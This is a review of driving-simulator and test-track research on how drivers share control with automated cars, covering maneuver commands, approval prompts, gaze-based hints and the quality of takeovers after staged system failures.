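The most striking evidence for H-Mode is a 2008 simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues. Ten people aged 18 to 59 used a sidestick to drive along a winding road with a speed limit of 50 km/h. They drove manually, in Tight Rein, in Loose Rein and with full automation. In some runs they also did a visual search task on a monitor beside them. They solved an average of 6.6 search tasks in manual driving and 35.2 with full automation, and their mental workload fell as automation increased.

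At the end of each person's last run, the automation failed in a bend and a sound announced the failure. All five people driving in Loose Rein stayed on the road, although some briefly crossed into the oncoming lane. All five using full automation left the road.

Flemisch and colleagues call these data preliminary, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If five of the ten drivers would have left the road in either mode, a random split would have put all five in the fully automated group only 1 time in 252. The cause of the difference is less clear. The Loose Rein drivers had a hand on the stick and had to add a little force in bends, while the others were free to let go. Both groups were only following a road, so neither had maneuvers to choose. The result therefore supports keeping the driver's hands involved in steering, which Conduct-by-Wire does not do.

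The later version left more decisions to the driver. Baltzer and colleagues tested it with 20 people aged 19 to 34 on a simulated three-lane motorway. Participants rated the division of control in Loose Rein as the most comfortable, at 6.1 out of 7. They felt safer in Loose Rein than in Tight Rein, and enjoyed having more to do than in Secured Rein. These results are encouraging for maneuver-based driving in general.

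Participants also rated their awareness of the current mode at 5.35 out of 7 on average. The standard deviation was 1.93, so some of them must have been quite unsure. Self-ratings also cannot reveal the most dangerous case, in which a driver is confident about the mode but wrong.

### Sharing control or taking turns

The choice between H-Mode and Conduct-by-Wire is part of a wider dispute about whether driver and automation should share control or trade it by taking turns. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents a debate that the three had been holding in front of students for about ten years. Abbink defends sharing control through forces on the wheel and pedals, de Winter defends trading it, and Petermeijer looks for common ground.

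Abbink argues that drivers who constantly feel what the automation is doing learn its limits and can correct it without switching it off. Drivers with a hand on the wheel might therefore notice steering faults that drivers who only choose maneuvers would miss. Abbink also cites the 2008 experiment but describes the failure as silent, although a sound warned the drivers. The sound makes the result look worse for full automation, because drivers using full automation left the road despite the warning.

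De Winter replies that the forces can be too weak to feel when driver and automation agree, so drivers can't rely on them to know whether the system is on. When the two disagree about a lane change, the driver has to steer against the automation's force. Software that predicts the driver's intention can reduce such conflicts but will sometimes be wrong, as it was in the first overtaking attempt on the Stanford track. Sharing can also change how fast people drive. In one simulator study that de Winter cites, drivers averaged 113.3 km/h with shared steering and 105.7 km/h without it.

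His strongest argument concerns emergencies. Using results from a simulator study by Bhardwaj and colleagues, he considers 1,000 emergency steering maneuvers in which the automation steers correctly 99 percent of the time and into oncoming traffic otherwise. He estimates 10 collisions if the automation steers alone, 55 if it shares control using strong forces and 228 if it uses weak ones. These estimates are a good reason to let reliable automation override the driver at the last moment, as H-Mode already does, but they have little bearing on who should choose an ordinary lane change.

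Few experiments have compared shared and traded control directly. In one, Petermeijer and colleagues (2022) had an automated car on a test track follow a path very close to a parked car. With traded control, drivers took over, which switched the automation off. With shared control, they could steer further away while the automation stayed on, but had to push against the wheel. The drivers preferred shared control to traded control.

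A maneuver-based car would offer a third possibility. A Conduct-by-Wire driver could command a position farther from the parked car without taking over or pushing against the steering wheel. De Winter and colleagues mention maneuver-based control only as another approach to consider, so their debate doesn't settle how it compares with shared control.

Petermeijer suggests trading control on simple roads, such as motorways, and sharing it where the surroundings are more complex and the automation may fail without notice. If he is right, continuous contact matters least on the quiet stretches where maneuver commands leave the driver idle, provided the car can signal a takeover well in advance. A car that needs constant supervision can't reliably do that. But he also warns that there is little evidence that holding the wheel keeps people attentive, and that after long use drivers may have their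 hands on the wheel without paying attention.

Some evidence from car owners favors sharing. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 American owners of partially automated cars. When the driver steered within the lane, the Ford and Nissan systems kept lane centering on, whereas the Tesla and General Motors systems of the time switched it off. Owners watched videos of traffic situations and said what they would do. Ford and Nissan owners were more likely to want to steer towards the side of the lane in every situation, and to want their hands on the wheel when a large vehicle was in the next lane.

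These are stated intentions, and people who like to steer may choose different cars. The survey also found that most owners in all four groups believed their system stayed on while they steered. Many Tesla and General Motors owners were therefore wrong about what would happen when they turned the wheel, so systems that hand over control completely can also leave drivers unsure who is steering.

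## When the automation asks the person for a decision

In Conduct-by-Wire and H-Mode, the driver takes part in driving throughout the trip. In another group of designs, the car drives itself, and a person makes a decision only when the car cannot judge a situation or when the person wants it to do something different. Most of the experiments on these designs come from Ulm University, where researchers studied cars whose occupants may watch a film or work until they are needed.

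These designs are meant for drivers who have not been watching the road, and do not rely on maneuver choices to keep them attentive. Their success depends on whether someone who has just looked up from a screen can give a good answer.

### A question instead of a takeover

Suppose the car finds something standing in its lane on a rural road. A person would soon see whether it is a breakdown, an accident or a badly parked car, but the car registers only an object that isn't moving. The usual remedy is to ask the driver to take over. Walch, Sieber and colleagues, in *Towards Cooperative Driving* (2016), argue that this is often unnecessary, because the car can still steer and brake and lacks only a judgment. They propose the following sequence:

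1. The car detects that it has reached a limit, alerts the driver and explains the problem.
2. It searches for solutions. If it finds none, it asks the driver to take over.
3. If it finds some, it offers them as options, such as passing the obstacle or turning off before it.
4. If the driver picks one, the car carries it out and continues to drive itself.
5. If the driver rejects them all or doesn't answer, the car asks the driver to take over. If that fails too, it stops.

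A driver who takes over has to understand the traffic and steer through it within the same few seconds. *Cooperative Overtaking* (Walch, Woide and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that drivers steer less steadily after a period of automation. A driver who only answers a question doesn't have to steer, but still has to understand the traffic. Hesitation can also be less serious, because a driver who ignores an offer to overtake stays behind a lorry, while one who ignores a takeover request may end up in an emergency stop.

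The scheme depends on the car detecting when it needs a decision from the driver. If it misjudges a situation and doesn't detect the error, it won't ask, so the driver gets no chance to help.

Walch and colleagues tested the sequence with 32 people in a driving simulator. Participants watched film trailers while the car drove at 80 km/h. A broken-down car then blocked the lane. The automated car alerted them 200 meters before the obstacle, slowed to 40 km/h and offered two or three options, always including the option to take over. The median response time was 10.4 seconds by touch and 11.9 seconds by voice, and a third option added less than a second. Some participants waited for the spoken question to finish, so the decision itself was probably quicker.

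In a third of the trials, all the car's proposals were illegal because a sign closed the road ahead, and the driver should have taken over. Participants accepted an illegal proposal in 19 of these 128 trials, or 15 percent. They accepted a legal proposal in 238 of the 256 trials that offered one. They clearly weren't agreeing to everything, but 15 percent is a lot given that the researchers had told them some proposals might break traffic rules. Ten people made the mistake. Three of them had misunderstood the sign, but they account for only five of the 19 trials. The researchers also rewarded fast answers, which may have encouraged some of the other mistakes.

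### Overtaking without a clear view

A wrong answer is more dangerous when the car needs help overtaking on a two-lane road. A slower vehicle in front hides the oncoming lane from the car's sensors, but the driver may be able to see more. *Touch Screen Maneuver Approval Mechanisms for Highly Automated Vehicles* (Walch, Baumann and colleagues, 2017) compared three ways of approving such a maneuver. In the simplest, one tap on "overtake now" started it. In the second, the same button stayed inactive for 3.5 to 6 seconds, which gave the driver time to look. In the third, the driver tapped "plan overtaking", heard an instruction to check the left lane, and then tapped "lane free".

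Eighteen people, three of whom had no driving license, played a quiz on a tablet until the car prompted them for a decision. They used each design to pass a slower car, pass a standing car and enter a priority road at a T-junction. Six of the 162 trials went wrong, four with the single tap and two with the countdown. Two ended in head-on collisions, as the simulated car had no collision avoidance. In two more, the car finished overtaking just in time, and in the other two, the driver cancelled the maneuver after sending the car into cross traffic.

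Nobody made such a mistake with the two-step design. That makes sense, because with "lane free" the driver has to state a fact about the traffic, while with "overtake now" the driver only states a wish. But there were only six errors, and even if all three designs were equally safe, there would be about a 1 in 12 chance that none of the six occurred with the two-step design. All six errors came after the design had already worked at least once.

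In *Click or Hold*, Walch, Mühl and colleagues (2018) then compared clicking a button once with holding it down until the car had reached the other lane. Clicking scored higher for usability, and with both methods 14 of the 16 participants preferred approving the maneuver to overtaking manually. The published trials show that people like this arrangement, but not that people use it safely, because there was no oncoming traffic at the moment of approval.

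The 2019 overtaking experiment tested this. Thirty-two people rode in a simulated car that had caught up with a vehicle doing 70 km/h. They worked on a memory task on the touchscreen until the car asked whether to overtake. Once they approved, the car took two to three seconds to move into the oncoming lane. From there its sensors had a clear view, and it could finish the maneuver without the driver. If it detected an oncoming vehicle while moving across, it returned to its lane.

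In the first 12 trials, the oncoming lane was empty whenever the question appeared, and participants approved after 2.5 seconds on average. In the next trial, without warning, a car was approaching at 100 km/h from about 246 meters away. At those speeds, it would have passed in roughly five seconds.

Eight of the 32 participants waited for it to pass. The other 24 approved too early, and only four of them corrected the mistake without help. For the remaining 20 (62.5 percent of all participants), the car had to abort the maneuver at least once. Ten people wrongly approved again after their first attempt had failed.

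Walch and colleagues attribute the errors mostly to their own set-up. To provoke errors, they had the car follow only 18 meters behind the slower vehicle, and participants complained that they couldn't see past it. The car's ability to abort probably also contributed. One participant had tried approving and cancelling to get a better view, and others may have kept pressing until the car went through with the maneuver. After the car had intervened, one person reported that "this experience increased my trust in the system substantially". That is a worrying conclusion to draw from one's own mistake, particularly because the car sometimes reacted very late. When the system intervened, the oncoming vehicle was 75 meters away on average, but only 47 centimeters away in the worst case.

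The researchers recommend the hold button because it let drivers cancel faster. Drivers who noticed a mistake cancelled after a median of 0.12 seconds when they only had to lift their finger, and 2.04 seconds when they had to click again. But the comparison includes only five cancellations by lifting and three by clicking. Some of the five may not have been deliberate, since people rarely react to something they see within 0.12 seconds, and the researchers had already discarded four other cancellations, at around 0.15 seconds, as probable touchscreen faults. Lifting a finger may well be quicker than clicking again, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

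### Looking in the wrong place

A crosswalk experiment gives a better idea of how people arrive at a wrong answer. In *Don't You See Them?* (Walch, Lehr and colleagues, 2019), a simulated car asked 25 people whether the crosswalk ahead was clear. Until then, they had been doing a visual search task. In one situation, three pedestrians stood on the right side of the road while a fourth walked towards the crosswalk from the left. Each participant met this situation twice, and in 16 of the 50 trials they told the car to drive on. Two of them cancelled at the last second.

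The eye-tracking data were usable in nine of the 16 trials. In none of these did the participant look at the left side of the road before pressing the button. They looked at the touchscreen and to the right, where the three pedestrians were standing, and pressed after 3.8 seconds on average. Similarly, in the overtaking experiment, only 6 of 27 participants looked in the rear mirror before approving when a car was coming towards them, although another vehicle was following them.

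People do look up when the car asks, but they seem to look at whatever is most obvious and answer based on that. This makes the problem harder to solve, because checking that the driver's eyes are on the road would not have prevented many of these mistaken approvals.

The error rates are a poor guide to real traffic, since the researchers designed the situations to catch people out. Real roads could be worse in one respect, though, because the owner of such a car might have approved hundreds of safe maneuvers before a dangerous one, while participants in the overtaking experiment had approved a dozen.

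Walch and colleagues propose comparing the driver's gaze with the car's model of its surroundings. The software projects a narrow cone from the driver's head in the direction of gaze and records which objects fall inside it, when and for how long. If the driver has not looked at the left-hand sidewalk, the car can draw attention to it. The overtaking study suggests that the car should reject an approval from a driver who probably hasn't checked the traffic.

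The technique has limits. When nine people deliberately looked at a crossing pedestrian, the tracker registered the glance only 83 percent of the time, so the car would sometimes unnecessarily prompt a driver who had checked properly. A glance also doesn't prove that the driver noticed the pedestrian, as the researchers acknowledge.

A more basic limit is that the car can recognize that the driver has overlooked a pedestrian only if its own sensors have detected that pedestrian. It then needs the driver only to judge whether the pedestrian intends to cross, and it could wait instead of asking. If an oncoming car is hidden behind a lorry, the automation can check only whether the driver looked towards the oncoming lane. Its power to abort an overtaking maneuver is limited in the same way, because it depends on the sensors detecting oncoming traffic. If they could always do so in time, the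 car would not need to ask the driver.

Giving the driver a better view avoids this problem. After the overtaking experiment, the Ulm researchers recommended that the car ask earlier, keep a longer distance and move towards the center of the road. In *Should I stay or Should I go?*, Pichen and colleagues tested a "Sneak Peek" function that let 27 people in a simulator shift the car sideways before deciding whether to accept an overtaking maneuver. Drivers can then look past the vehicle in front without first approving a maneuver they aren't sure about. This should help drivers who want to check, but not those who answer without looking.

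### Pointing out what another driver will do

A person can also help the car without choosing a maneuver. Wang, Weisswange and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Vehicle Cooperation on Prediction-Level*, built a system at the Honda Research Institute that lets the driver mark a vehicle likely to change lanes. They point out that a menu of maneuvers may not match the driver's reason for intervening. A driver who notices a lorry running out of merging lane knows what it is about to do, but may not know whether to brake or change lanes.

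The underlying automation, which Honda had already demonstrated on public highways, estimates how likely each nearby vehicle is to cut in. It relies on typical patterns, such as a fast car closing in on a slow one with a gap beside it. Its model does not cover a lorry at the end of a merging lane, so it predicts that the lorry will go straight on. If the driver looks at the lorry and presses a button, the software raises the probability of a lane change to 100 percent. It then replans as usual, weighing safety, comfort and the desired speed.

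Eye trackers are imprecise, so the software needs a way to decide which vehicle the driver means. For each vehicle it calculates

*e* = *d*/*r*,

where *d* is the vehicle's distance from the driver's line of gaze and *r* is its distance from the driver's own car. This is the sine of the angle between the gaze and the vehicle, and the software selects the vehicle with the smallest value. Suppose one car is 20 meters away and 1.5 meters off the line of gaze, and another is 60 meters away and 2 meters off. Their values are 0.075 and 0.033, so the software picks the second. Going by *d* alone would have favored the nearer car.

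The researchers first tried the system themselves in a simulator. When they marked a van on an entrance lane, the car slowed smoothly to let it in. Without the hint, the car braked hard once the van moved over.

The follow-up study, *Hybrid Eyes* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2022), replaced the button with a double tap on the steering wheel. Fifteen people completed three simulator sessions and could mark vehicles only in the middle one, where they gave about ten hints each. In that session, the car got within two seconds of the vehicle ahead 4.8 times on average, compared with 7.0 times in the others, and spent a total of 20 seconds that close, compared with 25.

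These gains are useful, but the researchers chose scenarios that the automation was bad at predicting. The gains would probably be smaller in ordinary traffic, where a hint is more often redundant or wrong.

However, neither the participants' trust nor their user experience differed significantly between the sessions. Only 49 percent of the hints changed what the car did. The rest had no effect, sometimes because no change was necessary and sometimes because of the software's limits. For example, its planning excluded vehicles more than about 100 meters away. Nine of the 15 participants found it annoying or confusing when nothing noticeable happened. Others felt obliged to keep helping, and one objected, "If I start indicating all the time, it does not feel automated."

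Even so, giving hints is much safer than giving approvals for a driver who hasn't been paying attention. A wrong hint makes the car more cautious, so it slows down or changes lanes for no reason, whereas a wrong approval makes it less cautious and can send it into oncoming traffic. Unnecessary braking on a motorway still carries some risk of being hit from behind, so Wang and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the driver's hints cannot compromise safety at all. The drawback is that such hints can never get the car out from behind a lorry.

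### Requests from a passenger

The Ulm and Honda designs rely on people judging some situations better than the car does, an advantage that may not last. Detjen, Geisler and Schneegass (2019), in *Maneuver-based Driving for Intervention in Autonomous Cars*, give a reason to involve people that would apply even if the car never needed a human fallback. The car doesn't know everything its passengers want. A passenger might want to pass a truck that is blocking the scenery, or leave the road for a meal.

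Detjen and colleagues think maneuver commands would be better than a steering wheel and pedals for answering the automation's requests, because passengers of a fully automated car would be out of practice at driving and might not face forward. As in Conduct-by-Wire, the car would have to show which commands it can currently carry out, and it could also list its upcoming maneuvers.

The danger of thoughtless approval mostly disappears here, because the car itself judges whether a request is safe.

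The case for maneuver commands in particular is weaker than it looks, though. Stopping for a meal is a change of destination rather than a maneuver like passing the truck, and a hungry passenger would rather name a restaurant than command the car into an exit lane. Many passenger requests probably belong to the navigation level, which leaves a fairly small set about the driving itself, such as overtaking, keeping further from a truck or slowing down.

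Later work by Detjen and colleagues has concentrated on how people request a maneuver. In a study where participants devised their own commands, the researchers concluded that voice is an efficient way to choose a maneuver and that gestures could replace it when passengers are talking to each other. They then compared voice and gestures with touch input in *Maneuver-based Control Interventions During Automated Driving* (2020).

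### Remote operators

A driverless car can also request a decision from someone in a control center. In the most basic form of remote operation, that person drives the car over a mobile network with a steering wheel and pedals. Connection delays make this difficult, and the operator sees only what the car's sensors transmit. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann et al., 2022) describes three alternatives in which the operator makes a decision and the car drives.

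| Method | What the operator does | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoint guidance | Clicks a series of points on a map or camera image | Plans a trajectory along them, taking account of what it senses |
| Interactive path planning | Chooses one of several paths that the car proposes | Refines the path and follows it |
| Perception modification | Outlines an object and marks the area as free or blocked | Does all the planning and driving |

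Interactive path planning is the closest to Conduct-by-Wire. The software generates many possible paths, groups similar ones and shows the operator the best of each group, for instance one to the left of an obstacle and one to the right. With waypoints, the operator also decides roughly where the path should run, a decision that a Conduct-by-Wire driver leaves to the car.

In perception modification, as in the Honda system, the operator corrects the car's model of its surroundings and leaves the maneuver to the car. But operators typically use it to tell the car that something harmless, such as a plastic bag, is not an obstacle. This makes the car less cautious, so a mistake can be as serious as a wrong approval.

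By 2022, according to Majstorović and colleagues, the robotaxi company Zoox had demonstrated its vision of waypoint guidance and perception modification on the streets of San Francisco, and the teleoperation company Ottopia had shown interactive path planning in Tel Aviv.

Like the drivers in the Ulm experiments, remote operators may have to judge a scene they haven't been following. They see less of it than someone in the car would, but answering the automation's questions is their job, and unlike those drivers, they aren't watching a film when a question arrives. They may also have more time than a driver approving an overtaking maneuver at 70 km/h, who has to judge a closing gap. A car under waypoint guidance can stop until it receives its next instructions, although this makes its progress slow and stop-and-go.

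## Whether choosing maneuvers keeps drivers aware and ready to take over

In a car that needs constant supervision, the driver can't wait for a prompt to take over. If the argument from attention is right, drivers who choose maneuvers should keep better track of the traffic than drivers who only watch the automation, and should take over more reliably when it fails. Researchers in Darmstadt looked for signs of this in a simulator and later in a car on a test track.

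### Commands on a simulated motorway

In Michael Schreiber's motorway experiment with the touch display, giving maneuver commands did not significantly change how long drivers looked at the road. According to Franz, participants gave commands along the whole route, and the number of commands was similar from person to person. On average, each participant commanded about 64 lane changes in 120 km, which at 120 km/h is roughly one a minute. These drivers had to make decisions often, so the result may not apply to an empty motorway.

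Most participants also correctly answered questions about how to operate the system and what its limits were. They did worse on questions about functions they had rarely used during the experiment. Schreiber concluded that drivers interact with the system and do not withdraw completely from the driving task.

The data support this modest conclusion, but they don't show that the commands kept drivers attentive. Schreiber compared the commands only with manual driving, and people who only watched the automation might have looked at the road just as much. Gaze times and correct questionnaire answers also don't show whether a driver can take over within a few seconds.

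### The PRORETA 3 car

Pfromm tested takeovers directly, using the PRORETA 3 project's car, a modified Volkswagen Passat. It had a stereo camera, a long-range radar and four more radar sensors for the areas beside and behind it. Six networked computers interpreted the data.

The driver operates the car with two stalks on the steering column. Pulling the first one switches on a mode called Cooperative Automation, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes. Moving the same stalk up or down changes the desired speed. The second is the indicator stalk, which the driver can use to command a turn on the approach to a junction or a lane change on a straight with two lanes. The car's location therefore usually determines whether "right" means a turn or a lane change. A band of blue light around the interior shows that the mode is on. Braking or pushing the first stalk switches the mode off.

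Pfromm divides the work between driver and car according to the four-level model of Hollnagel and colleagues.

| Level | Driver | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Plans the route | – |
| Monitoring | Checks the state of the system and whether it does its tasks correctly, watches the surroundings | Watches its own speed, the road layout, signs, traffic lights, priority rules and other road users |
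| Guidance | Commands maneuvers, sets a desired speed | Offers possible maneuvers, determines the actual speed and path |
| Stabilization | – | Steers, accelerates and brakes |

Neglecting to choose maneuvers has different consequences from neglecting to monitor the car. If the driver gives no command, the car may take the wrong road, which the driver will soon notice. If the driver stops monitoring, nothing happens until the car makes a mistake.

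### Four failures on an airfield

Seventy-seven people took part, 49 men and 28 women, with an average age of about 40. None had been in an earlier trial of partial automation or maneuver-based driving. They drove laps of a 1,900-meter circuit on an airfield near Darmstadt. The circuit had two junctions, a traffic light, a narrow stretch, an obstacle on the long straight, and speed limits of 50 and 30 km/h. For safety reasons, there was no other traffic.

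The first two laps were in an assisted mode called Safety Corridor, in which people drive by hand and the system warns them or intervenes only in critical situations. The next two were in Cooperative Automation, with everything working. The researchers told participants that the system was still being tested, but not that it would fail. Participants remained responsible for supervising it.

The car then failed on three of the next four laps. There were four kinds of failure, and each participant experienced three of them:

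- **Red light:** The car did not brake for a red light. To stop at the line, the driver had to brake as hard as possible within 2.2 seconds.
- **Curve:** The car did not steer into a bend. After about 4 seconds, it entered a one-way street in the wrong direction.
- **Straight:** The steering wheel turned by about one degree and the car drifted to the left. It reached the edge of the road after about 6 seconds, and the experimenter stopped it if the driver had done nothing.
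- **Speed limit:** The car passed a 30 km/h sign at 50 km/h and did not slow down until it reached the next bend, about 15 seconds later.

Pfromm used video recordings to determine whether and when drivers intervened. He counted a firm grip on the steering wheel or a foot on the brake pedal as taking over. Afterwards, he asked the drivers whether they had noticed anything and judged from their answers whether they had recognized the failure.

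| Failure | Took over | Average time to first reaction | Recognized the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 39 of 39 (100%) | 1.7 s | 35 of 37 (95%) |
| Curve | 64 of 71 (90%) | 2.6 s | 60 of 74 (81%) |
| Straight | 43 of 51 (84%) | 3.2 s | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Speed limit | 25 of 55 (45%) | 3.3 s | 18 of 55 (33%) |

Drivers reacted faster when they had less time, and Pfromm infers that they adapt to the urgency of the situation. The averages include only drivers who reacted, so the average for the speed limit leaves out more than half of the drivers.

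### How good the takeovers were

The perfect score at the red light is less reassuring than it looks, because this failure always came second and all 39 drivers had already seen the car fail once. Pfromm found no significant effect of order in the situations where he could test for one, but each group had only 16 to 21 drivers.

Drivers who took over at the red light did not necessarily stop in time. They took 1.7 seconds to react on average, with a standard deviation of 0.54 seconds. If the times were roughly normally distributed, about one driver in six took longer than 2.2 seconds, which was too late to stop at the line. Six drivers reached for the steering wheel first, and one of them never braked.

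The steering failures were fairly gentle. On the straight, drivers had 6 seconds before the car left the road, and those who reacted took 3.2 seconds on average. A car that veers by one degree at 120 km/h can cross the lane marking in about 1.6 seconds. Drivers might react faster when the situation is more urgent, as they did at the red light, but even there the average was 1.7 seconds. About one driver in six did nothing on the straight, even with 6 seconds to react, though all of the drivers later said they had noticed the car leaving the road.

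Pfromm asked drivers why they had not reacted, and for each failure the most common answer was that they had trusted the system. For the speed limit failure, 12 of 26 gave this reason and another 10 had noticed nothing.

The missed speed limit is the most informative failure, because most drivers knew about the limit but didn't compare it with what the car was doing. When Pfromm asked, 49 of 55 said they had seen the sign, yet only a third recognized that the car had failed to slow down. The eye tracker recorded only 24 of 45 looking straight at the sign, but the others may have remembered it from earlier laps.

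This supports the objection that choosing maneuvers gives drivers the wrong kind of awareness for noticing faults. A driver can choose every turn correctly without checking the speedometer, and in this car, adjusting to speed limits was automated.

Most of the drivers were unaware of this failure when asked about it. Indifference can't explain that, although they may have had little reason to intervene at 50 km/h on an empty airfield, and they did rate this failure as the least critical of the four. The car covered about 210 meters in those 15 seconds, which could have taken it past a school on a public road.

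### What a takeover request adds

In some runs, the car asked the driver to take over when the failure occurred, using a sound and a message in the instrument display. The request made a significant difference only for the speed limit. In Pfromm's comparison, 8 of 23 drivers took over without a request and 16 of 18 with one.

The comparison leaves out 14 of the drivers who received no request. Since 25 of all 55 drivers took over, only one of those 14 can have done so. So 9 of the 37 drivers without a request took over, or 24 percent. This is a better estimate of how often drivers notice such a fault and act on it by themselves than the overall 45 percent.

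The request also led 9 of the 18 drivers who received it to reach for the steering wheel first, although the car was steering well and only needed to slow down. Pfromm points out that the message included a picture of a steering wheel. Five of these nine drivers then braked and four did not. Counting only drivers who braked, the request still helped, with 12 of 18 braking compared with 9 of 37 without it. But only 5 of the 18 later recognized that the car had failed, so most had obeyed the message without understanding what was wrong.

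At the red light, all drivers took over with or without the request. Only 2 of 20 recognized it as a request to take over, although about half had looked at the display. Pfromm suggests that they were too busy stopping the car to interpret a message. The request did not shorten average reaction times by a statistically significant amount for any of the failures. For the speed limit, the average was 3.9 seconds without the request and 3.0 seconds with it, but the two groups had only 8 and 16 drivers, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

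Earlier warnings work better. In a study by Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers who were not watching the road avoided a stationary object when the car warned them 5 to 7 seconds in advance. Pfromm assumed the failures in his experiment were unpredictable, so he had the car issue the takeover request only when a failure occurred.

Even this overstates what a real car could do. The researchers staged the failures and could trigger a request whenever they liked, but a car that overlooks a speed limit doesn't detect the error. The request therefore helped most in a failure where a real car probably couldn't issue one.

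### Drivers' view of their own job

After the laps without failures, Pfromm asked drivers to list their own tasks and the system's. The table shows how many of the 68 respondents named each driver task in Cooperative Automation.

| Driver's task | Named by |
|---|---|
| Command maneuvers | 62% |
| Choose the desired speed | 22% |
| Be ready to take over | 22% |
| Monitor the system | 12% |
| Monitor the surroundings | 3% |

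Drivers nevertheless rated their understanding of their tasks above 6.5 out of 7 on average. They had also heard before the drive that they had to supervise the system.

The percentages probably exaggerate the problem. Pfromm asked an open question to avoid suggesting answers, and he notes that people may understand a task without mentioning it. In the assisted mode, drivers did all the normal steering themselves, yet only 69 percent listed steering as one of their tasks. Some of those who left out monitoring must also have known that they were supposed to do it.

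But the gap between 62 percent for commands and 12 percent for monitoring the system is too wide to dismiss. It suggests that giving commands, which involves a stalk and a symbol, displaces monitoring, which involves neither. If so, maneuver commands could even do some harm, by making drivers think they have done their part once they have moved the stalk. Pfromm's study can't show whether this happens, because he did not ask the same question of people who supervised a car without giving commands. They might have mentioned monitoring more often, since they would have had little else to list.

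Pfromm draws a more hopeful conclusion. Because drivers understood the tasks they actively carried out, he recommends involving them in everything the car can't do reliably. For example, the car could ask them to confirm each speed limit it detects. That would help when the car misreads a sign, but if it missed one completely, as in his experiment, it wouldn't ask, and drivers would have to notice that the request was missing. If requests were frequent, drivers might also get used to confirming without looking, as some participants in the Ulm experiments did when approving maneuvers.

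He also suggests training. Driving schools teach people to drive by hand, and his participants had only a brief introduction to their new role. Training seems worth trying, particularly because experiencing failures did not noticeably improve recognition of later ones.

### Awareness compared with driving by hand

Pfromm also compared situation awareness in Cooperative Automation and the assisted mode while both were working properly. He used the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, a questionnaire in which people judge their own awareness after a drive. On its scale from −14 to 46, the average score was 26.1 in the assisted mode and 24.3 in Cooperative Automation.

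The difference is small and barely statistically significant. Pfromm used a one-sided test, which looks only for a decline, and obtained a p-value of 0.035. A two-sided test on the same data would give about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 limit. The questionnaire is also a weak measure for this purpose, because people can't take into account what they failed to notice. The same drivers were sure they understood their tasks.

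Eye-tracking data from 42 of them are consistent with this. Pfromm counted fixations, moments when the eyes rest on something, over short sections of the track. The figures are averages.

| Section | Irrelevant surroundings, assisted | Irrelevant surroundings, Cooperative Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Narrow stretch | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Curve | 0.9 | 3.1 |

All three increases were significant. Fixations on the road, signs and other objects relevant to driving fell significantly only on the narrow stretch, from 36.5 to 33.1. In the curve, they fell from 34.7 to 33.0, which could be chance. Drivers in Cooperative Automation therefore looked around a little more but still spent most of their time watching the road.

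Franz's pieDrive users also looked around more than they did in manual driving, and the difference was larger on their last drive than on their first. Pfromm measured his participants after only one practice lap in Cooperative Automation. If drivers generally become less attentive as they get used to giving commands, he measured them when they were close to their most attentive.

Drivers also reported less mental effort with Cooperative Automation, rating it 17 on a scale up to 150, compared with 27 in the assisted mode. Both ratings are low, and the lower one is unsurprising because the car does the steering.

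### What the test track could not show

None of this evidence shows whether choosing maneuvers helps, because drivers in the assisted mode not only gave no maneuver commands but also steered and used the pedals themselves. The small decline Pfromm measured could mean that handing over the steering lowers awareness considerably and giving commands restores most of it, or that handing over the steering lowers awareness slightly and the commands have no effect. Pfromm acknowledges this and calls for a comparison with partial automation in which the driver does not command maneuvers.

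The order of the laps adds to the uncertainty. Everyone drove in the assisted mode first, so they knew the circuit better by the time they used Cooperative Automation. That familiarity may have made them look around more, regardless of the driving mode.

A more basic problem is that the drivers gave commands but made hardly any choices. They commanded turns at the two junctions because the course went that way. They changed lanes at the obstacle because the experimenter told them to on the practice laps, and by the later laps they knew what to do. With no other traffic, they never had to look for a gap or decide whether overtaking was worthwhile. The argument from attention depends on drivers having to read the traffic in order to choose, so a study without traffic can neither confirm nor refute it.

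The failures occurred only in Cooperative Automation, so they have no control group. Other experiments with passive drivers differ too much for their takeover rates to serve as a comparison. Pfromm cites a 1993 simulator study by Hahn in which all 52 participants took over when full automation failed because lane markings were missing. In the study by de Waard and colleagues, half did not take over. *Supporting the changing driver's task* (van den Beukel, van der Voort and Eger, 2016) describes a 2013 experiment in which drivers who were out of the loop and about 1.5 seconds behind another vehicle failed to avoid a broken-down vehicle in 47.5 percent of cases. Pfromm's results for the steering failures and the red light fall between these extremes, and the type of failure matters at least as much as what the driver was doing beforehand.

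Other studies that Pfromm reviews did vary the degree of automation within one experiment. Damböck and colleagues (2013) tested 24 people in a simulator under manual, assisted and partially automated driving, and found that reaction times grew longer as automation increased. Strand and colleagues (2014) tested 36 people and also found that drivers became less able to take over as automation increased. These results give reason to expect that Conduct-by-Wire drivers, who have handed over both steering and speed control, will react more slowly than drivers who have handed over only one. The results don't show whether choosing maneuvers would reduce this delay.

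### Commanding an overtaking maneuver or steering through it

*The Effect of Varying Levels of Vehicle Automation on Drivers Lane Changing* (Madigan et al., 2018) comes closer to testing the choice that a maneuver-based car offers. The same people drove under three conditions. In the first, they drove manually. In the second, the car drove itself, but they had to take back control to overtake a slower vehicle. In the third, they moved the indicator lever and the car overtook by itself.

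When drivers had to take back control, they began to overtake slightly later than in the other two conditions. Their lane changes were rougher than in ordinary manual driving, with larger deviations in speed and lane position and higher sideways acceleration. Drivers generally preferred using the lever.

The timing is mildly encouraging for maneuver commands. Drivers who used the lever started to overtake earlier than those who had to take back control, so delegating the maneuver did not seem to delay the decision. But they may have started earlier just because moving a lever is easy, so this doesn't establish that they checked the traffic as carefully as a manual driver would.

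The rough lane changes suggest a risk for any design that relies on the driver as a fallback. These drivers took back control voluntarily, for a maneuver they had chosen, and still steered less smoothly than usual. A Conduct-by-Wire driver whose automation fails has to take over without having planned to. Maneuver commands spare drivers from taking over while the automation works, but they also remove the practice that might make a takeover smoother.

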